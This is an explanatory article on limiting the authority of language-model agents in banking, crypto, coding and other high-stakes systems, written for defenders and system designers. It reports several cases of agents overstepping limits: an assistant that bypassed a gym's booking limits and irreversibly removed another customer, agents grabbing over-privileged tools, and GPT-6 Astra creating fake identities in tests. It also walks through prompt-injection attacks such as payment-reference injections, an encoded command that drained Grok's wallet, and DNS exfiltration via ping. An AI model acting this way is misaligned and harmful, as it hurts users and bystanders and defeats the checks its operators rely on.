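# Limiting the authority granted to language models in high-stakes systems

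## What it means to limit a language model's authority

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers make one by running a training algorithm over a very large body of writing. As David C and Paul J explained in *ChatGPT and large language models* in March 2023, the algorithm turns the relationships between words into a probability model, which the LLM uses to answer the text a user gives it, called the prompt. On its own, a model can do little harm except through what readers do with its answers. But organisations now connect models to bank accounts, company records, industrial equipment and defence systems, so the text a model produces can trigger actions by other software. Limiting a model's authority means deciding what its output may cause without approval from a person or another program, and building the system so that the limit holds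 whatever the model produces.

### From a request to a changed record

Suppose a customer of an online shop types into the help window that she has a new email address and would like the shop to use it. The shop's application, which is ordinary code, builds a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, a description of the operations the model can request, perhaps the customer's record, and her message. The model then produces a short piece of structured text that names an operation (change email address) and the values to use in it (her account number and the new address). This text is a tool call, a request for other software to do something. The tool call does not itself change the address. The application reads the request and either refuses it or uses its own credentials to update the address in the customer database. It then adds the outcome to the prompt, and the model writes the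 reply that the customer sees.

An LLM component is a language model that forms one part of a larger software system. It becomes an agent when it works towards a goal in a loop, making a tool call and using the result to choose the next one until the task is done. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an LLM agent as the model together with its tools, memory, planning, external data sources and the privileges it needs to act.

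When a user gives a task to an agent, the request no longer determines which operations will run. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that the agent chooses which tools to call, in what order and with what values, which other agents to recruit, and when to stop. Each of these choices is a decision about authority that the user never sees. In their example, a user asks for a report, which the agent could draft on the local machine from approved records or produce by sending the same records to an outside analysis service. Either plan would satisfy the request, but the second would disclose the records.

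A limit can act after a model makes a tool call and before the record changes. Meta's AI support assistant for Instagram, which helped with account recovery, seems to have lacked such a limit. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a video that hackers released on Telegram at the end of May 2026 showed an attacker asking the assistant to link somebody else's account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code, which allowed a password reset. Over the same weekend, attackers briefly defaced several accounts, including that of the Obama White House. Meta did not comment on the video but said it had resolved the issue. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of language models, thought the trick hardly qualified as an attack on the model, because the attacker just asked and the assistant had the power to comply. The hackers said the method failed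 against accounts with a second login factor, a check outside the model that does not depend on what anyone tells the model.

### Ability, permission and authority

A model may be able to do things it is not permitted to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, describes a general-purpose model instructed to act as a research analyst. The instructions make some outputs more likely than others, but the model can still write a valid order to a stockbroker. Whether the order is placed depends on the model's permissions. A permission is a specific right to use a resource or carry out an operation, which software records and checks. If the model's permissions do not include placing orders, the software blocks the order.

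People often skip this second layer and instead tell the agent in words what it may do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) contrasts the precise boundaries of ordinary access control with natural-language instructions, which are ambiguous and depend on context. For example, "Deal with my invoices" might mean file them or pay them.

A component's authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through other programs and people that act on its output. This is broader than its permissions. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, adapts the distinction from work of the 1970s and illustrates it with a password file and two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read the file and Bob does not. But Alice also has permission to send messages to Bob, and if Alice's code sends Bob copies of the file, Bob can obtain everything in it. Bob therefore has authority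 to read the file, but a list of Bob's permissions would not show this. Determining Bob's authority requires knowing which programs may contact which others and how each one behaves.

If the program at the other end changes its behaviour, your authority therefore changes too, even though your permission stays the same. The computer scientist Alan Karp explained this in reply to Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, a thread on a mailing list about access control.

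A similar case occurred on 4 May 2026. Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. Bankrbot, a separate program, moves cryptocurrency when it finds a command in a public post. Its operator, Bankr, automatically sets up a wallet for every account that interacts with it, and had done so for Grok's. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, someone posted an encoded command for Bankrbot to send tokens, and Grok decoded it in a public reply. Bankrbot then sent three billion tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000. The original post is gone, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* qualifies most of the sequence with "reportedly". But Bankr's team confirmed, in a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, that an injected prompt got Grok to issue a transfer instruction.

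Grok only wrote a reply. The attacker had reportedly widened the wallet's transfer privileges beforehand by sending it a membership token. Bankrbot's developer said that an earlier version had a fixed rule to ignore replies from Grok, and that a rewrite had left the rule out. Grok's authority therefore grew because another company edited Bankrbot.

A model can also have authority through the people who act on its output. If a model isn't permitted to make payments but drafts recommendations that a clerk always signs, it has in practice a good deal of authority to pay.

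Permission settings are a poor guide to what a system can do. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) instead examines which participants, acting together, can bring about each outcome. In its bank example, a case handler wants to compensate a client. A handler with direct payment access can do this alone, and a handler without payment access cannot do it. If the handler may only request a payment and a separate reviewer must approve it, the client can still get the money, but both must act. The paper also checks 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, in three coding agents. OpenCode's planning mode restricts the ordinary file editor, but it could reach the same 537 outcomes as the normal working mode because the agent could still run shell commands. In OpenAI's Codex, moving from approval mode to "Full Access" added only two outcomes to the existing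 597, but it raised the share that the assistant could reach alone from 53 to 100 per cent.

### The NCSC's advice of August 2023

On 30 August 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on cyber security, published an early official warning on this subject. *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, by David C, addressed organisations that were putting models into their products after the release of ChatGPT. It compares an LLM with beta software, a trial version released before the product is ready. David C suggested that an organisation building on a beta product might keep it out of transactions on the customer's behalf, and would hopefully not fully trust it yet. The post advises similar caution with LLMs but does not forbid any use of them.

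The advice on design is firmer. An organisation should arrange its system and data flows so that it is happy with the "worst case scenario" of whatever the application may do, however well the model usually behaves. If a bank is not content for an assistant to send a customer's money to a thief, it has to remove or restrict the assistant's right to make payments. After the Grok incident, it seems wise to apply this worst-case test to authority as well as permissions, because a list of what Grok itself could do would have suggested that the worst case was an embarrassing post.

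David C's own illustration was a bank whose assistant answers account holders' questions and takes instructions about their finances. The theft goes as follows:

1. An attacker sends the customer a transaction request and hides a text meant for the assistant in the transaction reference.
2. The customer later asks the assistant an innocent question: "am I spending more this month?"
3. To answer it, the assistant goes through the customer's transactions, and the attacker's text enters the prompt along with the rest.
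4. The model follows that text as an instruction.
5. The assistant sends the customer's money to the attacker's account.

The fourth step is prompt injection, in which a model treats text it was given to process as an instruction to follow. Martin R, in *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, a companion post published the same day, used the term more broadly for any input that a user designs to make a model behave in an unintended way, including attacks typed into a chatbot. The bank example, in which the attacker never interacts with the assistant and the customer does nothing wrong, is a variant that specialists call indirect prompt injection. Martin R also outlined a remedy, a rules-based system on top of the model that would stop damaging actions even when a prompt asks for them.

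Security testers have since carried out much of this scenario on real banking assistants. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe sending a €0.02 transfer with instructions in its description field. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the assistant at bunq, a large European digital bank, followed those instructions. It showed a phishing message in the bank's own app, disguised as a request to log in again. The bank had filters in place, but the testers' company, Blue41, reports that the text looked harmless when examined in isolation. Blue41 sells monitoring for such assistants, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. Unlike in the 2023 story, no money moved, although a customer who believes such a message may supply the missing step. The bank has since fixed the flaw. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS*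 (2026) reports a related weakness, also through payment references, at a bank whose chatbot could also trigger actions. That bank fixed it two days after the report.

### Immaturity and structural weakness

David C's post gives two reasons for caution. The first, and the only one the word "beta" fits, is that the technology was immature. Suppliers changed their models without notice, which could break prompts that had worked, and a start-up selling a service in 2023 might not exist two years later. The technical community did not yet fully understand what the models could do or where they were vulnerable. These problems can pass as the technology matures, as they do with most new technology.

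The other reason is that research was suggesting an LLM inherently cannot distinguish an instruction from the data that comes with it. David C wrote that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology" and that there was no sure remedy yet. By December 2025, David C was arguing in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there may never be a complete remedy.

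The two reasons call for different responses. If immaturity were the only problem, an organisation could test each new model and widen its permissions as the results improved. When the weakness is structural, better results are not enough to justify wider permissions. Newer models may follow injected text less often, but an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so the organisation has to restrict what the model can do for as long as it uses models of this kind.

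Three years later, the first reason is somewhat weaker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October 2026 that banks had detected personal agents inside customers' accounts. The agencies still complain of immature standards and gaps in security tools, so the standards and tools around the model are part of what remains "in beta". They also count prompt injection among the weaknesses that agents inherit from LLMs.

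The Instagram case fits neither reason very well. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have received a plain instruction from a user, through the proper channel, to do something the system allowed it to do.

### What makes a system high-stakes

Martin R advised care before introducing an LLM into a "high-risk system" but did not define the phrase. A system can reasonably be called high-stakes if a wrong action in it could cause harm that is large, is impossible to undo, reaches many people at once, or falls on people who did not choose the risk.

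Cryptocurrency transfers show why reversibility should be considered separately from size. Once a wallet has signed and broadcast a transfer, CryptoSlate notes, recovery depends on the other party, public pressure or the police. Bankr's developer said that 80 per cent of the funds came back, but no limit in the system had secured their return. Scale also matters, because a flaw in a shared assistant can expose everyone who uses it, and bunq, for example, has more than 20 million customers. The harm can also fall on people who did not choose the risk. The owners of the stolen Instagram accounts took no part in the conversations that led to the thefts.

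The stakes depend on the system a model is used in, not on the model itself. David C mentioned a chatbot that a hostile user had coaxed into making upsetting statements, which soon appeared on social media, and judged this a small risk to the organisation's reputation. If the same model had access to payments, it could lose a customer's savings. In the introduction to their May 2026 guidance, the six agencies note the growing use of agents in critical infrastructure and defence, but recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

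## Why a language model cannot be relied on to keep its own limits

An organisation could try to limit an assistant through its standing instructions, with rules such as never paying a new payee or never opening another customer's file. The model will usually comply. But it receives these rules as text in the same prompt as the customer's message and any documents the application has fetched, and nothing in the model guarantees that the organisation's text will take priority. Older software had a problem that looks similar, and engineers found a complete remedy for it, but that remedy does not work for language models.

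### Instructions and data in the same prompt

Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Early sites often built these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could read or change the entire database. Parameterised queries prevent this attack, which is known as SQL injection. The programmer sends the database a command with a gap in it, and the database determines what the command will do before the visitor's text fills the gap. The database can then store the text or compare it with other text, but it cannot run it, whatever the text contains.

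In the December 2025 post on prompt injection and SQL injection, David C argues that an LLM has no place to separate instructions from data. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token from all the previous ones. The organisation's rules and a stranger's email are both just earlier tokens, and so are any labels a developer puts round the email to mark it as data. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model may do so, whereas a database would have stored the sentence with the rest of the CV.

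Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions over apparent instructions in a document. They can also mark documents clearly or run a detector over them. David C describes all of this as an attempt to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks it. These measures are useful because they make the model less likely to follow instructions a stranger has put in a document, but it can still follow them.

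### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer, who did not have permission to write to the billing file, named it as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

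Without anyone breaking in, the compiler used permission it held from one party to carry out another party's request. This made it a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone tricks into using them for a person who lacks them. Hardy's remedy was to make the customer supply the right to write to a file along with the file's name. The compiler would then have tried to open the billing file using the customer's own right, and the attempt would have failed because the customer had none.

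The bank assistant that pays a thief is a deputy of this kind, because it uses the customer's permissions to follow the thief's instructions. David C thinks this comparison is better than the one with SQL injection, but sees a difference in that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy. In Hardy's compiler, the file name came through a known channel from a known customer, so engineers could attach the access right to it. A model combines text from its owner, its user and any stranger whose document it reads, and its tool calls carry no reliable record of whose text caused them. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy".

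A more exact form of David C's 2023 worst-case test is that if an attacker can get text into the prompt, the designer should assume the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. Some risk will always remain after all safeguards are in place, and David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

### How far the argument goes

The argument shows that nothing inside the model can guarantee it will keep its limits, but not that the failure rate must stay high. David C claims only that prompt injection may never be *totally* mitigated, so successful attacks could still become rare. Human clerks are also confusable deputies, because they read their manager's orders and a forged letter with the same eyes and sometimes act on the letter. Banks employ them anyway and accept some fraud.

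The comparison with clerks is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can try a model thousands of times at little cost, often on a private account where the eventual victim will notice nothing. Unlike clerks, copies of a model are also identical, so a text that works on one copy will probably work on many. Whether training can make the risk small enough is therefore partly an empirical question, and an answer has to specify the attacker and the number of tries as well as the rate at which attacks succeed.

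### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that later studies have reused. The test simulates four workplaces (an office suite, the messaging program Slack, a travel agency and a bank), with 97 tasks that a user might set and a smaller number of goals that an attacker might have. In the bank, for instance, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. Pairing each of the 16 banking tasks with each of the 9 attacker goals gives 144 cases, and the four workplaces together give 629. In each case, the attacker's text is in data that the agent reads while doing the user's task.

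Ordinary code scores each run by comparing the simulated environment, such as accounts and inboxes, before and after. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. They report how often the attacker succeeds. An agent that did nothing would look perfectly secure by that measure, so they also report how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack.

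In tests that Debenedetti and colleagues reported in 2024, models solved fewer than 66 per cent of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25 per cent of cases, or 8 per cent with a detector added. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, apparently because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task just as they failed at the user's. These scores are now out of date, but the paper's warning still applies: it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, so a fixed list of attacks cannot show that a defence is sound.

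### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much a defence's measured success depends on the attacks used to test it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The original evaluations had mostly replayed known attacks or used generic ones. The team instead adapted its attacks to each defence, used plenty of computing power, and ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the twelve defences then failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

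| Defence | Known attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording that stresses the user's task (two defences) | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| A model trained to resist injection (Meta SecAlign) | 2% | 96% |
| Separate detectors that screen text (four products) | not given here | above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |

On a subset of the scenarios, human attackers collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69 per cent for the automated search. These figures call for some caution because the attackers had large budgets and, against the detectors, could see the detector's confidence each time. A few of the twelve defences address jailbreaks, in which users coax forbidden content out of a model, and the percentages are not comparable across defences. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attempts. But an organisation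 that buys a filter because of its near-zero score knows only how it performs against past attacks, and an attacker who has studied the filter is more relevant.

### The public competition

Among the studies here, the largest body of evidence on models rather than defences comes from a three-week public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, with a $40,000 prize pool. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, helped analyse the data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempted attacks on 13 leading models, each of which was compromised at least once.

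*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attack attempts by 464 participants, of which 8,648 succeeded. The attempts covered 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker succeeds if the assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it.

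Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are lower than the rates of harmful actions because a successful attack also required concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the concealment requirement. But attackers had the advantage of seeing the whole conversation beforehand and knowing exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as a forecast of how often real attacks succeed.

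Training has not solved the problem in any of the models tested. Only 0.5 per cent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Against every model, successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate as attempts increased, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. General ability was a poor guide to resistance (the correlation was weak and not statistically significant). The family a model came from mattered more, which suggests that developers' training choices make a real difference. However, models from different companies shared some weaknesses, which extends the problem of the identical clerks beyond a single company. In the follow-up test, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. One group of near-identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against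 nine models.

### Results for the models of 2026

Developers have since reduced the rates at which attacks succeed considerably. TechFeed reports that Anthropic, Gray Swan, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed a newer benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, after Claude models had come close to a perfect score on its predecessor. Attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in the summer of 2026, succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on this benchmark. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

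Zero failures in 129 scenarios is an impressive result, but from a small sample. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets in practice, which they are not, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). It also matters whether the testers used additional safeguards. For the earlier Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that attacks in the browser succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. Most of the protection in that test came from the safeguards, so an organisation that uses the same model without them should not assume the lower figure.

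In OpenAI's results, its models failed more often against indirect attacks than against direct ones, which come from the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks and about 0.05 per cent of direct ones. For its successor, GPT-6 Sol, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports 2.87 per cent for indirect attacks and 0.01 per cent for direct ones. The indirect rate is the one that matters for an assistant that reads other people's emails or payment references.

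Tests by other groups show that a model that resists every attack in one test can fail another. *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, a November 2026 study of attacks hidden in documents that models turn into compliance records, found an average success rate of 10.7 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.7 per cent against a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Sonnet 5 held four kinds of attack to 5 per cent or less, so at least one other kind must have succeeded much more often. In the same month, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, against which PromptArmor knew of no success on any other benchmark. PromptArmor works on AI security for companies, so it has a reason to find such weaknesses.

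### When is the risk small enough?

The success rate of a single attempt understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Published figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 allow a rough check of this formula. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and concern an older benchmark. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and concern an agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

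| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The real figures are lower than the formula predicts, presumably because some scenarios withstand every attempt while others fail after only a few. For Opus 5, going from one attempt to 15 still multiplies the attacker's success rate by ten. At that rate, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 10,000 account holders would succeed against about 200 of them. The benchmark uses attacks chosen for their strength, so ordinary criminals might do worse, though someone who finds a new attack might do considerably better.

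David C's argument therefore does not show that training can never make the risk small enough. A risk of 2 per cent after 15 tries is probably small enough already for an assistant that can only summarise newsletters. It is too high for one that can empty a savings account, and a further tenfold improvement would not entirely settle the matter, because the figure covers only the attacks that somebody has thought of and included in the test. It puts no upper limit on how often a new attack could succeed. A check in ordinary code that refuses any payment to a new payee does have a known worst case, provided that the code is correct and the model cannot bypass it. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of several companies that make these models, also conclude that training needs support from the design of the surrounding system, for example by keeping untrusted text away from the agent's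 decisions.

### Failures without an attacker

A language model would still make mistakes even if training eliminated prompt injection. It produces text that is likely given the prompt, and likely text is sometimes false. A reader may notice an error in a conversation, but an error in a tool call may be a wrong account number or amount that other software acts on. If a customer has two similar orders and asks for a refund on one, the model may request a refund on the other. Code can check that the order exists and that the refund does not exceed the price, but it cannot check which order the customer meant.

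An agent may also complete a task correctly but use far more power than the task needs. To find out when someone's next meeting is, it could use a tool that reads the calendar or one that searches the whole workspace, including emails and files. Both give the answer, but the second exposes much more if anything goes wrong. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents choose the more powerful tool when a less powerful one would do. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, an agent had a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 (which was also one of the models tested), and then human reviewers, checked that each tool could do the job alone, so the agent had no practical need for the higher-privilege ones. The agent had up to five turns, and the simulation made calls to the lower-privilege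 tools fail with temporary faults such as a dropped connection. A scenario counted against the agent if it used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

Six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool when a modest one would have sufficed in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9 per cent, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Temporary faults made this behaviour much more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, but it turned to one in 13 after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two. The faults had nothing to do with privilege, and a third modest tool was still available. A person might also turn to a powerful tool too soon, but an organisation can decide who has access to it. The scenarios are artificial because every modest tool would have sufficed, which an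 agent in a real system could not know. Even so, the pattern is awkward for operators, because agents reach for more power when something is already going wrong.

Agents may take more authority than they need partly because, as Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, they rarely have any means of comparing how much authority their options require. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) later tested this by running the same 544 scenarios on eight models with each tool's privilege level in its description. The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not help. When the models were also told to prefer lower privileges, the best-performing set-up finished 51.1 per cent of scenarios without using a risky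 tool, up from 18.8 per cent. In nearly half the scenarios, the agent still either used a risky tool or failed to finish, and the study recommends the labels as a complement to enforcement.

An agent can also do what the user asked in a way that the user would never have approved. On 10 August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant in Australia had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed, by making unapproved changes in the booking system. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The next day the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) issued advice on the case and linked it to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Only a place in a gym class was at stake, but no attacker was involved, and the person who lost out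 had never dealt with the assistant. The gym's limit on advance bookings evidently did not stop a program that looked for a way around it, and ASD advises online services to expect agents that find and exploit such weaknesses quickly.

Specification gaming can begin in training, when developers reward a model for a score that only approximates good work. The company Reflection trained its Beam model partly on office tasks such as writing reports, which another model graded against a list of criteria. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a further check during training that withheld the reward when it detected shortcuts, such as unsupported claims about sources or attempts to influence the grading model. Such a check discourages the shortcuts it detects but may leave others in place.

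Newer models seem to stay within bounds more often. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But Socket also pointed to independent tests, described in OpenAI's documentation, in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on the people who maintain widely shared software. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution about its own alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

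## Established secure-design principles applied to language models

A model cannot guarantee its own limits, so the system around it has to enforce them. Much of the standard advice on containing a program that nobody fully trusts dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They pointed out that a designer would have to anticipate every possible threat to prove that a system prevents all unauthorised use. Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so they offered principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. They described the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If part of a design violates one, the designer should find out whether the violation matters.

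### The eight principles

| Principle | Definition | What it requires of an LLM component |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection mechanism small and simple | Put the checks in a short piece of ordinary code that a person can read in full |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule permits it | Start with no tools, and refuse any tool call that no rule covers |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | Check each tool call and its values when it arrives, however many came before |
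| Open design | Do not depend on keeping the design secret | Assume that attackers know the standing instructions, the tools and the filters |
| Separation of privilege | Where feasible, require two keys | Make a large payment only if a second, independent party agrees |
| Least privilege | Give each program and user only the privileges the job needs | Let an assistant that answers questions about spending read transactions but not send money |
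| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | Keep each customer's conversation, stored memory and credentials apart |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | Show an approver the payee and the amount in plain terms |

The principles apply to the protection mechanism, the part of a system that decides what the other parts may do. An LLM is normally one of those other parts, but if a designer uses a second model to judge its requests, that second model becomes part of the protection mechanism and has to meet the same standards.

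### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated bank, similar to one the NCSC described in 2023. A user asks about her spending in March 2022, and a note in one of her transactions contains an instruction to send a payment first. In the undefended run, the assistant sends $50 to the attacker. In the defended run, the model is still fooled and makes the same request, but the software blocks it because the permissions for this task do not include sending money. The assistant then goes back to adding up the spending.

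Privileges should limit the values a model can pass to a tool, as well as which tools it can call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu et al., 2025) describes an attack on the coding agent Devin, which had a tool that made programs on its machine reachable from the internet so that developers could test their work. A malicious web page got Devin to start a server that displayed all its files, and then to publish that server with the tool. The tool would expose any port (a numbered connection point on the machine). The paper suggests limiting it to a safe range of ports, and letting only someone outside the agent's environment change that range.

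### Fail-safe defaults

A designer can list either what a component may do or what it may not do. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred listing what is permitted because mistakes in that list are easier to notice. A user soon complains if the list omits a legitimate operation, but when a list of prohibitions omits a dangerous one, the system works normally and the mistake may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

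Lists of forbidden commands are especially weak against a language model, because it can write the same command in many ways. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested fifteen kinds of disguise, such as abbreviating file names and doing the work in Python instead of the usual command language. Of 117 disguised attacks that could actually run, 98.3 per cent succeeded with no check. Checking the text of each command reduced this to 43.6 per cent. A stricter design makes the agent fill in a form with an operation from a fixed list, a full file path and values of a set type, so the checking code does not have to interpret commands. Of only 18 usable attacks on this design, 22.2 per cent succeeded, so it is hard to say how much better it is.

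Refusing by default also depends on each permitted action being safe. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it ran "ping" without asking. Ping tests whether another computer responds, and it first looks up that computer's name. An attacker could use hidden text to get the agent to put a secret key in the name, and the lookup would then send the key to the attacker.

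### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder considered complete mediation, which means checking every access for authority, the main foundation of a protection system. It applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the check belongs at the tool call. Giving an agent a broad credential at the start of a session does not provide complete mediation, because nobody then checks how the agent uses it.

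Identifying the source of a request is harder because the user who set the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. This separation reintroduces the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority is tricked into misusing it for someone who lacks that authority.

Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The first version of Jing's system was open to attack because it relied on an earlier approval of an action's description. An agent could get a harmless script approved, replace the script's contents and then run it. In a live test, two of seven attacks of this kind deleted a decoy file. Jing then tied each approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact contents, which the software recalculated just before running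 them, and none of the seven attacks ran. A later version blocked only 77.8 per cent of attempts to reuse old approvals. Making each approval valid only once raised this to 100 per cent.

Payments have a similar problem when a person approves what a screen shows but the system executes something else. *Provable Authority* (2026) notes that European rules already tie a customer's authentication code to a specific amount and payee, and proposes tying it to every important detail of the transaction.

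A system can check every action and still allow too much in total. If the limit for a single payment is £100, an agent can make fifty payments of £99. Code can add up payments fairly easily, but judging what an outsider could learn from many small disclosures is much harder. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such totals among the main unresolved gaps.

### Separation of privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that a lock requiring two keys, like the one on a bank deposit box, is also relevant to computer systems. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Prompt injection is a form of deception, so the two keyholders should not be vulnerable to the same injection. A second copy of the same model reading the same document is a poor choice for the second keyholder,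 and even a model from another company may share some of the first model's weaknesses.

Designers have tried several ways to make the second party more independent. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, one model proposes a risky call and another, which has no tools, judges it. An agent may also edit the file that controls how a program is built, but only a human can approve the edited version, and any later change cancels the approval. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires confirmation from at least two sources before stored information gains more influence over an agent's actions. The sources must be independent by construction, for example by using separate authenticated channels. This is a better test than counting approvals, since one attacker may be able to write several confirming messages.

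### Clark and Wilson's commercial model

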